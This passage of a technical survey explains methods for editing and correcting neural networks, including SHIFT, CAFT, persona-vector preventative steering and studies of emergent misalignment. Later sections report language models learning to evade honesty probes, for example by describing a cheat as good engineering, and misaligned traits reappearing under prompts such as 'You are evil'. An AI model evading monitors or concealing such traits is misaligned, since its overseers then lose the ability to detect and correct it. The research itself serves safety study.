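Replacing half of the statements with irrelevant sentences lowered the score only from 98% to 93%. However, human errors are more likely to be plausible but wrong explanations, which a model probably can't ignore as easily.

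### Triggers that are too narrow or too broad

A trigger that is too narrow leaves similar mistakes uncorrected, while one that is too broad changes answers that were right. Transformer-Patcher shows the difference most clearly, because Huang and colleagues also trained the new units without the requirement to stay inactive on other inputs:

| Task and training | Reworded inputs answered correctly | Earlier corrections kept | Original test accuracy kept |
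|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, with the requirement | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact-checking, without it | 94% | 61% | 84% |
| Question answering, with the requirement | 82% | 99% | 99.6% |
| Question answering, without it | 94% | 21% | 15% |

Testing only on the reworded inputs would favour the version that ruined the question-answering model. The broader triggers also caused a unit added for one mistake to activate on others and change answers that earlier units had fixed.

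The harm from a broad trigger also depends on how often the model is wrong. In the colour test, Steinmann and colleagues' memory applied a correction to about 27% of the mistakes and 3.2% of the correct predictions. For 10,000 images with a 31% error rate, that means about 830 mistakes and 220 correct predictions. At a 2% error rate and the same trigger rates, the memory would apply corrections to about 50 mistakes and 320 correct predictions. A more accurate model therefore needs a stricter trigger. On ordinary handwritten digits, where the original model was 97.7% accurate, the memory never reused a correction.

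Adding more corrections can make a trigger match more inputs even if the threshold stays the same, because each stored mistake covers another region of possible encodings. Steinmann and colleagues found that as the memory grew, accuracy fell on the images that triggered a correction.

ReasonEdit's trigger has a similar trade-off. Its distance limit is a percentile of the distances between stored entries. With limits below the 1st percentile, the model retrieved too little and answered fewer related questions correctly. With limits at the 5th percentile or above, it answered more questions about the stored facts correctly, but editing also changed more unrelated answers. Even at the chosen limit, the 1st percentile, editing changed between 5% and 15% of unrelated answers that had been right, depending on the model and the set of questions. GRACE changed only 1% or 2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP,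 but at least as many as ReasonEdit on two newer Qwen3-VL models.

Changing how similarity is measured can help with errors that adjusting the similarity limit can't fix. When Qiu and colleagues used encodings from one of the model's vision layers, different questions about the same image ended up close together, so the software could retrieve facts unrelated to the question. Encodings from a language layer grouped similar questions about unrelated images. The vision layer handled reworded questions well but not altered images, while the language layer did the reverse. Combining a vision encoding with a separate encoding of the text gave the best results on both.

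## What happens when an edited model is trained further?

Further training can repair the damage that an edit causes, because the remaining units adapt to the removal of the others. It can also undo the correction. If the training data still reward the original mistake, the model may relearn it through other units that carry the same information.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose a classifier reads a biography and decides whether the person is a nurse or a professor. Its training data contain only female nurses and male professors. It has three components:

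- m responds to nursing words, and is 1 for nurses and 0 for professors.
- g responds to "she" and "her", and is 1 for women and 0 for men.
- n responds to women's first names, and is 1.5 for women and 0 for men.

The classifier answers "nurse" when this score is positive:

score = m + 4g + 0n − 2

The classifier gets all the training biographies right, but it labels male nurses as professors and female professors as nurses. A person notices this and ablates g. Female nurses now score −1, so the classifier answers "professor" for everyone.

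Training then resumes on the same data. Whenever the classifier labels a nurse as a professor, the training rule adds that biography's activations to the matching weights and 1 to the constant. After one such step, the classifier labels the training biographies correctly again. The new score is 2m + 1.5n − 1 if the names component is still there, and 2m − 1 if the person also ablated it.

| Biography | Original | g ablated | Retrained, names left in | Retrained, names ablated too |
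|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse (in training data) | 3, nurse | −1, professor | 3.25, nurse | 1, nurse |
| Male professor (in training data) | −2, professor | −2, professor | −1, professor | −1, professor |
| Male nurse | −1, professor | −1, professor | 1, nurse | 1, nurse |
| Female professor | 2, nurse | −2, professor | 1.25, nurse | −1, professor |

Retraining corrects the male nurse in both cases. But if the names component is still there, retraining undoes the ablation's correction of the female professor. The ablation of g also has to stay in place during training. If the person had only set the weight on g to zero, the same training step would have raised it to 1.

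### Nurses and professors

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this sequence on a real language model. In their method, SHIFT, a person judges which sparse autoencoder components are irrelevant to a task. They used Bias in Bios, a public collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender perfectly predicted profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

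The classifier was a simple linear one that took its input from Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaging the activations over all the words in a biography. The researchers corrected it in four steps:

1. They estimated how much zeroing each component would change the classifier's error on the training biographies. The estimate averages ten gradients taken between the component's current value and zero. In the earlier example where a single gradient predicted an effect of 10 and the true effect was 0.5, this method would predict 1.
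2. They inspected the 67 components with large effects, looking at the text that activated each one most and the words it made more likely.
3. They judged 55 of these irrelevant and ablated them. One was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to nursing terms such as "RN".
4. They retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

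The table shows the results on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the answer matches the person's gender when "nurse" counts as female, so 50% means the answers are unrelated to gender. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
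| 55 components ablated (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Limited to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 units ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 components ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Ablation produced most of the improvement, and retraining added 4.6 points overall and 13 for the worst group. Gender accuracy fell slightly during retraining, so the classifier doesn't seem to have relearned the bias through the remaining components. Software that chose 55 components using gender labels from the balanced data did no better overall than human judgement, and did worse on the worst group.

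The retraining changed only the linear classifier, while the language model stayed fixed with its ablations in place. Marks and colleagues didn't test training the whole language model on the same biographies, which would have given it more ways to recover gender because the gendered words were still in the text.

They also planned a version of SHIFT that ablated ordinary units, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential components and units for this task from 0 to 100. The components averaged 81.5 and the units 36.0.

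### Would deleting the pronouns have worked?

Bias in Bios may be too easy a test. Marks and colleagues report that many of the influential components simply detected gendered pronouns or names. Researchers who reran the experiment ablated only the 10 components that respond to individual words, before the language model combines them. Profession accuracy reached 85.6% without retraining, close to the 88.5% from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave about 84%, but accuracy for the worst-performing group was 58.5%, compared with 72.3% after ablating the 10.

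The same researchers then tried working without the autoencoder. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text. With activations from an early layer, it scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With activations from the layer SHIFT had used, it scored 86.5% overall.

This is an objection to the test more than to SHIFT. Inspecting components might reveal a bias nobody had thought of, whereas deleting words works only if someone already suspects a gender bias. But the experiment doesn't show that advantage, because the people who inspected the components had built the bias into the data themselves. A better test would use a fault that deleting words couldn't remove, such as a tendency to prefer flattering answers to correct ones. Later studies have tried similar methods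 on harder datasets, some using an AI system to make the judgements.

### Moving images on a map

With SHIFT, a person chooses which components to remove. *SpaceEditing* (Wei, Xia and colleagues, 2022) instead lets people specify where an image's activations should be, then trains the network to put them there. It takes the 512 activations that an image classifier computes for each training image and displays the images on a two-dimensional map, where images with similar activations are close together. Users drag any image that seems to be in the wrong place to a better one.

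A position on the map doesn't correspond to a unique set of 512 activations, so the software works out a target from nearby images. It combines the activations of same-class images near the new position into a target, P, and those of other-class images near the old position into a point to avoid, N. Closer images count for more. If m is the moved image's activations, retraining adds this penalty to the usual classification error:

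max(‖m − P‖² − ‖m − N‖² + δ, 0)

The penalty is zero when the squared distance to P is smaller than the squared distance to N by at least the margin δ. If the squared distances are 9 to P and 4 to N, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 9 − 4 + 1 = 6.

In three studies, each with only 700 or 800 images, retraining with the user's edits gave better classification results than retraining without them. An archaeologist used the system to help a classifier date ancient Chinese bronzes, a deep-learning researcher used it on pictures of rubbish, and six graduate students used it on pictures of heads facing in different directions. In the rubbish study, the user's first few moves made little difference, and accuracy rose clearly only after further rounds with more moves.

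The system highlighted misclassified images and drew a line towards the cluster for the correct label, so software could have made many of the same moves as the users. Wei and colleagues didn't compare the users with an automatic procedure that moved every highlighted image to its correct class, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the users' knowledge.

### Training only a few units

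Another way to limit the side effects of training is to let it change only the units linked to the fault. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried this on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. The judgements came from AI models instead of people. One model wrote sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and a judge model checked that each was of the intended kind.

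The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers using autoencoder components from several layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They converted the probe's weights into weights on the models' ordinary units and selected the highest-scoring units, about 3% of the total. They then fine-tuned only these units, training the model to give non-sycophantic answers to prompts that invited agreement.

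The results were mixed. The table shows how often the models chose the sycophantic answer on three sets of two-choice questions:

| Questions about | 2B model, before | 2B model, after | 9B model, before | 9B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

Sycophancy on the political questions rose in both models, although O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as a reduction on all three sets. Both models also became more willing to accept delusional statements, though they mirrored users' opinions less. The smaller model's scores of about 50% are hard to interpret, because a model would score about 50% whether it had stopped responding to the user's views or started guessing.

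The evidence that these particular units cause sycophancy is also weak. A probe on the raw activations, without the autoencoder, selected different units, but training those gave a broadly similar pattern. There was no comparison with a random 3% of units. Yang and colleagues had found that large enough random selections can do surprisingly well in vision transformers.

### Preparing a model for later corrections

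Sinitsin and colleagues reversed the usual order by training the model for editing before anyone found a mistake. Their method, Editable Training, practises on simulated corrections. For each batch of training data, it picks an image and a label, which is usually wrong, and takes up to ten gradient steps to make the model give that label. It then scores the result:

total loss = ordinary loss + c₁ × (failure of the correction) + c₂ × (change in other predictions)

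The numbers c₁ and c₂ set how much each part matters. Training calculates how the original weights affected the whole simulated correction, then adjusts those weights so that the next correction works better and has fewer side effects.

On a small image dataset with ten classes, correcting one prediction in an ordinary model changed its overall error rate by an average of 1.77 percentage points. Editable Training reduced this change to 0.86 points and kept the error rate before any correction at 6.3%, but training took about 2.5 times as long.

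The researchers also fine-tuned an existing ImageNet classifier in this way and corrected its mistakes on 1,000 unusually difficult photographs. Each correction changed the overall error rate by 4.54 points in the original classifier and by 0.15 points in the best of the fine-tuned versions. Further training without practising corrections also reduced the change, to 1.62 points, so some of the improvement did not come from the practice.

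To see whether corrections carried over, the researchers matched each corrected photograph with the most similar image in the ordinary test set. A prepared model gave the corrected label to slightly altered copies of the matched image 86.7% of the time. This shows that the corrections spread, but not that they spread to images where they were right, because another network had chosen the pairs by comparing activations and the measure didn't check whether the corrected label was right for the second image. The researchers also didn't report how often the model gave that label to the same images before the correction.

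### Marking faulty pixels instead of units

Feedback can also improve a generator without anyone identifying a unit. *DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The researchers first trained a detector to mark the pixels in faults such as distorted hands, extra limbs, garbled words and watermarks. Its training data included existing human annotations, 2,000 difficult images that the researchers labelled by hand, and a much larger number that the detector labelled itself.

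They then generated pictures from 3,000 text prompts and adjusted the diffusion model to lower the detector's confidence at the marked pixels. The detector sends a correction signal back through the network, and training decides which weights to change. On 100 new prompts, the share of pictures with a detected fault fell sharply for three generators:

| Generator | Before | After | People who saw fewer faults after tuning |
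|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 82.7% | 22.0% | 63.6% |
| SDXL | 55.3% | 27.5% | 68.2% |
| Kolors | 65.3% | 29.3% | 61.0% |

The last column comes from 24 people who compared pictures made before and after tuning. Their preferences support the claim that faults became less common, but less strongly than the detector's figures do. The tuning trained the generators to score well with a detector, so some of the measured improvement may reflect faults that the detector missed. The same people saw almost no difference in overall quality.

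The method depends heavily on the detector. A detector trained only on earlier annotations had seen mostly faulty hands and faces, so it flagged nearly all hands and faces, including good ones. Tuning FLUX.1 with that detector turned its pictures into blur. Even with the better detector, tuning for too long made pictures overly smooth, although mixing in ordinary training on real images delayed this.

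### Do edits survive unrelated fine-tuning?

In the methods so far, further training is part of the correction. More often, someone edits a model and later fine-tunes it for another purpose. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested this second case with factual edits to language models, across 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning.

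The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning questions. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are the memory-based methods compared earlier. LoRA is a lighter form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
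| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that most edits to GPT-J survived fine-tuning, while full fine-tuning erased most edits to Llama 2. Neither full fine-tuning nor the other form tested was consistently safer. The paper also reports that the damage depends on both the editing method and the new task, even when the new training data don't mention the edited facts.

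When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model doesn't necessarily return to its old answer. One model's original answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked was Paris. An edit changed it to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Some edits that had initially failed also started to work, perhaps because fine-tuning removed other edits that were interfering with them. An overall success rate can therefore hide both the edits that were lost and the ones that began to work.

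Freezing the edited layers failed to protect the edits when Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 AlphaEdit corrections to Llama 2 and fine-tuned only the other layers. The edits' success rate fell from 100% to 60.3%. They report a higher rate, 90.6%, after fine-tuning every layer, but that comparison is doubtful because elsewhere they give 52–57% for what appears to be the same model and edits after light fine-tuning of all layers.

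The memory formula suggests one reason why freezing fails. An edited layer applies its correction in proportion to how well the incoming key matches the corrected one. If fine-tuning the earlier layers turned the key (1, 1) from the two-input example into (1, 0), the edited layer would apply only half of the correction, although its own weights had not changed. Cheng and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Fine-tuning changed activations more than editing did, across more layers and in a nearly perpendicular direction. The edits that survived had also changed activations more to begin with.

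He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, ran similar tests on image generators and concluded that edits generally fail to persist. Their results look better for one kind of edit, which aimed to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw men and women equally often for prompts such as "CEO" and "housekeeper". The table gives the average imbalance over six professions, where 0 is an equal split. DoRA is a variant of LoRA, and DreamBooth teaches a generator a particular subject from a few pictures.

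| Later fine-tuning | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Full | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The edited model remained more balanced than the unedited one after every kind of fine-tuning. He et al. were more pessimistic, partly because they counted any change as a loss. The largest "degradation" they reported was for teachers after LoRA fine-tuning, where the imbalance fell from 0.53 to 0.24, an improvement by their own definition. Some professions did get worse, such as CEOs, whose imbalance rose from 0.50 to 0.70 after full fine-tuning. With only 30 pictures per profession, smaller changes could be due to chance. Edits to objects' appearance and people's identity also weakened after fine-tuning.

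These studies tested weight edits, which further training can overwrite directly. Further training can't overwrite an ablation that software applies every time the model runs, but it can still cause other units to produce the same fault, as the names component did in the small example.

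## Can an edit during training stop the fault from being learned?

The methods so far repair a fault that a model already has. Developers can also apply an activation edit during fine-tuning, to stop the model from learning a fault that its training data would otherwise teach. They then switch the edit off before using the model.

Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, which researchers reported in 2025. Language models fine-tuned to write code with security holes also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, attribute this to a spurious feature. The prompt that generated the training code asked for well-hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example combined insecure code with a malicious persona. Models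 trained on the same code presented as educational material did not become broadly misaligned.

### Removing a direction at every training step

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, introduced a method, known as CAFT, for controlling how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. It has four steps:

1. Software finds candidate directions in the model's activations. It either takes the components of a sparse autoencoder or applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between the original model's activations and those of an ordinarily fine-tuned copy.
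2. Researchers read the text that activates each candidate most and pick out the directions that seem to stand for something unwanted. For insecure code, some of these responded to text about crime, violence or secrets.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model while removing those directions from its activations at every step.
4. They run the finished model without the removal.

The first two steps use only the training data and the fine-tuned copy's replies to generic prompts. People therefore judge what a direction means, and nobody has to see a harmful answer first.

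The removal in the third step is a projection:

h′ = h − VVᵀh

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and the columns of V are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Vᵀh measures how much of each direction h contains, and multiplying the result by V gives the part of h to subtract.

Suppose a layer has two units and the unwanted direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). The only direction perpendicular to it is u = (0.8, −0.6), which represents something useful, such as knowledge of code. An activation of (5, 0) equals 3v + 4u. The projection removes 3v and leaves 4u, or (3.2, −2.4).

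The projection also changes what the earlier layers learn. Training works backwards through the network, computing how each layer's output should change to reduce the error. If moving this activation by (2, 1) would reduce the error, that change is 2v + u. The projection removes 2v, so the earlier layers receive only u, which is (0.8, −0.6), and get no signal to produce more or less of v.

After training, the projection is removed and the activation can again be (5, 0), with a component of 3 along v. The hope is that the later layers have not learned to use this component for the new task. In the simplest case, training changes a weight in proportion to the activation entering it. Since the activations entering the next layer during training had no component along v, fine-tuning leaves that layer's response to v unchanged.

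### Insecure code, pronouns and double questions

Casademunt and colleagues report that CAFT cut misaligned answers about tenfold in the insecure-code experiment, though the effect varied by model and method. They found that directions from PCA worked best, reducing misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

They report no loss of performance on the training task, but other figures suggest a small one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list CAFT's results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. With PCA, 0.5% of the model's answers were misaligned, and 84.8% of its code had the vulnerabilities it was trained to write. With autoencoder components, the figures were 2.4% and 87.3%. In their own runs, ordinary fine-tuning produced vulnerable code 93.9% of the time, though differences between the two sets of runs could explain part of the gap.

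A model might become less misaligned just because the edit makes it learn less of everything. To check this, Casademunt and colleagues also trained ordinary models on fewer examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than ordinary models that wrote vulnerable code at the same rate. Directions researchers chose by reading also worked better than random directions or the top-ranked ones, so the human judgement helped.

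The other two tasks had a misleading cue in every training example. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the pronoun that fitted grammatically, but the right pronoun always matched the gender associated with the profession. In the other, the model saw two multiple-choice questions at once, each with its own set of answers, and had to learn to ignore one. The test examples reversed the cue, so a model that relied on it would score near 0%, worse than guessing.

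Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most versions of the double-question task. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and autoencoder components worked better than PCA on these tasks. An earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), reports that removing autoencoder components eliminated the gender cue and succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of the double-question task. In one combination, CAFT could not separate a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns. The researchers had trouble finding components that belonged to only one of these related ideas.

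These tests are demanding because the shortcut that worked throughout training gave the wrong answer on the new inputs. But the researchers had built the cues into the data themselves, as in the SHIFT experiment. They also say that for emergent misalignment, adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better than CAFT. CAFT is intended for cases where nobody can supply such examples.

### Who chooses the directions

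Reading directions takes time, and when Casademunt and colleagues had AI models do it, the results were worse than with human readers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that CAFT requires this work for each new model and that its developers had tested it against misalignment on only two models. The paper recommends stopping training early as a simpler remedy.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests the causal effect of each candidate autoencoder component instead of relying on a label that sounds right. It adds the component to the original model to see whether misalignment increases, then pushes against it in the misaligned model to see whether misalignment falls. This requires a misaligned model and a way to score its answers.

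Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method, GRASP, requires no judgement. It fine-tunes the model normally, finds the strongest single pattern in each weight change, then fine-tunes the original model again while blocking changes along that pattern. It removes no directions from the activations, so the model can still use what it already knew. The method assumes that the unwanted feature dominates the weight changes, which the researchers expect when the feature is consistent across examples and the task itself is varied.

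A model trained on insecure code with GRASP gave no misaligned answers to 800 general prompts after two or three passes through the data. After three passes, 92.3% of the code it wrote was vulnerable. When the researchers instead blocked a direction calculated from labelled answers, 0.6% of answers were misaligned after one pass and 3.3% after two. They think the model had found other directions to encode the persona in. Casademunt and colleagues had also warned of this "leaky" behaviour in CAFT, and said that even a perfect block might lead a model to learn some other fault.

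### Adding the unwanted direction instead

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do the reverse in *Persona vectors*, adding the unwanted direction to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. They call this preventative steering and compare it to a vaccine.

A person supplies only the name and description of a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. Software generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, then calculates the persona vector, v, by subtracting average activations, as for other steering vectors. During fine-tuning, the software adds εv to a layer's activations, where ε sets the strength. Unlike a projection, this changes the activations by the same amount whatever they already contain.

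To see why it helps, suppose a model starts with 0 of the trait and would fit its training data best with 5. Ordinary training moves the model's own activations up to 5. If the added vector supplies some of the 5, the weights have less to learn:

| Amount added during training | Change the model learns | Amount left after the vector is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | 5 |
| 3 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
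| 7 | −2 | −2 |

If the added vector is larger than the model needs to fit the training data, training pushes activations away from the trait, and the model learns to produce less of it than it did before training. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at the start of training on "evil" answers. Training pushed activations towards the trait when no vector was added and away from it when the vector was added with ε = 2.

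After the model had trained on the data three times, another AI model scored the trait in its new answers from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without protection, 63.3 with ε = 1, 33.3 with ε = 2 and 2.8 with ε = 9. A random vector of the same length as the one used at ε = 2 left 98% of the trait, so the direction matters. But a reversed push doesn't always work well. For hallucination, it only lowered the score from 99.3 to 86.0. The table's single number is too simple because a real model can learn a trait in more than one way.

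### Why opposite edits can both work

Both methods weaken the link between the unwanted direction, v, and the training error. CAFT fixes the amount of v at zero, so the model can't improve its predictions by changing it. Preventative steering lets the amount of v change but adds enough during training that producing more no longer reduces the error.

The two edits can be the same in practice. If a model's activations normally have a component of −3 along v, setting that component to zero adds 3 in the direction of the trait. Researchers separately tested CAFT's two effects, changing the activations and blocking the training signal, on the same Qwen and Mistral models. In one model, changing the activations alone worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it didn't help at all, but blocking the training signal alone recovered most of the benefit.

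Grant and colleagues' results suggest that blocking alone may not be enough. When they removed the part of the training signal that pointed along the "evil" direction at every layer, without adding a vector, the score after one pass barely changed, from 90.0 to 89.6. Forcing that part to point away from the trait cut the score to 0.5, but doing this for longer made the model incoherent.

The results probably differ because of what the training data required the model to learn. Grant and colleagues' training answers were themselves evil, so a model couldn't imitate them well without learning the trait somehow, whereas insecure code can be written without a malicious persona. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the CAFT paper, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that training tends to take the easiest route to a lower error. If the only route goes through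 the blocked concept, the block has to withstand strong pressure from training. If there is another acceptable solution, the block only has to be harder to get around than that solution is to learn.

### What preventative steering changes besides the trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the vector after training reduced unwanted traits but could lower the model's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Preventative steering, which adds the vector during training, also reduced these traits but lowered the score little or not at all.

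A model can keep its general knowledge and still learn less of what its developers want to teach it. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, trained a Qwen model on 1,000 recent facts. This made it more likely to invent things, perhaps because a new fact and a made-up one look alike to the model. Both kinds of steering brought hallucination back to its original level, at different costs:

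| Training | Accuracy on reworded questions about the new facts |
|---|---|
| None | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning with the hallucination vector added | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, with the vector subtracted afterwards | 37% |

Chen and Arditi also used preventative steering while training on correct medical answers, which did not teach the unwanted traits. MMLU scores barely moved, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. The edit therefore changes behaviour even when the data would not have taught the fault. Less sycophancy and hallucination is welcome, but a similar change in other traits might not be.

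Grant and colleagues measured the loss of other learning more directly by writing all the "evil" training answers in capital letters. A selective method would let the model learn to write in capitals without learning the evil trait. Without protection, 99.4% of the text the model later wrote was in capitals. With ε = 2, this fell to 50.8%. Stronger settings that nearly eliminated the trait also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

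The hallucination vector also affects whether models refuse harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on answers that taught hallucination, with and without the vector. They then measured the trait and how often attacks from a benchmark called HarmBench got a harmful answer:

| Model | Hallucination with the strongest steering | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering |
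|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The vector affected refusals much more than hallucination, the trait it was meant to suppress. Tang and colleagues note that the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusals, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, successful attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test fell. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on that test rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

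There is less evidence about CAFT's side effects. In one test by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, a small model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 2.7% of general questions. Removing the direction during training, as CAFT does, cut this to 1.3%, and GRASP cut it to 0.5%. Removing the direction only after training cut it to 0.3%, but the model refused 65 of 800 questions and mostly stopped engaging with medical ones. As with preventative steering, editing during training did less damage than editing afterwards.

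### Training against a detector

Some researchers object to any use of measurements of a model's internals in training. They worry mainly about detectors such as probes, which read a model's activations and estimate whether it is, say, lying. Developers could add a probe's score to the training error as a penalty, to train the model to be more honest. But the model can also lower the score by lying in a way the probe doesn't recognise. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes the appeal of this approach and the risk that a measurement stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

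In the two-unit example, a probe might use the amount of v as its score. Penalising that score pushes the activation from (5, 0) towards (3.2, −2.4), where the score is zero. If the network can represent the same lie in other units, the penalty favours that representation, and the developers can no longer use the probe to detect the lie.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such measurements "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes both and accepts the argument for today's language models, but describes a kind of system to which it may not apply.

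Byrnes's example is compassion. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward or punishment. In Byrnes's account, the brain learns beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change to predict events better, while rewards change only what a person wants. A detector that reads beliefs and controls rewards therefore puts no direct pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable. A language model has no such separation, because the same training changes the whole model.

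The separated system can still fail if it happens upon a deceptive plan that the detector misses, because the reward will make it more likely to repeat that plan. Byrnes concludes only that the approach deserves research.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of experiments, distinguishes two ways of using a probe's score to train language models. If the score is part of the training error, training calculates exactly how to change the activations to lower it. In the usual forms of reinforcement learning, the score only changes an answer's reward, so training makes low-scoring answers more likely without calculating how to produce the same answer with different activations. Models have still learned to evade probes under this weaker pressure, sometimes by describing a cheat as good engineering. In some experiments, stronger penalties combined with a limit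 on how far the model could drift from its original behaviour made honest solutions more likely.

The methods for preventing and correcting faults differ in how they use internal measurements:

| Method | What it does during training | Does training reward a lower detector score? |
|---|---|---|
| CAFT | Removes chosen directions from activations | No |
| Preventative steering | Adds a chosen direction to activations | No |
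| GRASP | Stops weights from changing along a pattern | No |
| SpaceEditing | Penalises activations that are far from a user's target | No detector, but activations affect the training error |
| Probe penalty | Adds a probe's score to the training error | Yes, directly |
| Probe reward | Lowers the reward when a probe detects a fault | Yes, indirectly |
| DiffDoctor | Lowers a detector's confidence that a picture is faulty | Yes, directly, but the detector examines the picture |

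CAFT keeps the activation along the unwanted direction at zero throughout training, so training can't reward an answer for lowering it. The ordinary training error can still push the model to learn the fault in another way, as apparently happened when Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a labelled direction.

Nanda thinks researchers should study all these approaches, including training against probes, because developers already optimise models against imperfect measures of good behaviour. He is more worried about replacing a probe with a fresh one every few steps, which could eventually make a concept hard for any probe to find. The review treats this as less of a concern and suggests that periodic retraining might help. Critics who replied to Nanda want to keep internal measurements as an independent test. They argue that a model that stops showing bad behaviour after being trained against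 these measurements may only have become better at hiding it. Nanda answers that interpretability includes many techniques, which may not all fail together. The review likewise advises developers to keep some measures out of training, choosing ones that are unlikely to miss the same problems as the measures used in training.

That advice also makes sense for methods that never use a detector's score. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, the protected model's activations contained less of the "evil" direction than the original model's, yet the protected model still scored 33.3 for evil at the same default strength. A monitor that measured only this direction could therefore rate the model as safer than it was.

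A trait can also stay hidden from ordinary tests of behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studied a method that resembles preventative steering but adds an instruction, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", instead of a vector. Models trained on insecure code with that instruction behaved well without it. But telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misaligned behaviour back, and even an instruction to write insecure code did so to some extent.

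## How do researchers test whether similar errors are prevented?

To test whether an edit prevents similar errors, researchers run the original and edited models on the same new inputs and compare their answers. The meaning of a good score depends on where those inputs came from and how well less carefully chosen edits would have scored.

### Scoring an edit

Let f be the original model, fₑ the model after an edit made for input e, and y(x) the right answer for input x. Yang and colleagues define the three standard measures roughly as follows:

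reliability = share of corrected inputs e for which fₑ(e) = y(e)

generality = share of pairs (e, x), where x is similar to e but played no part in the edit, for which fₑ(x) = y(x)

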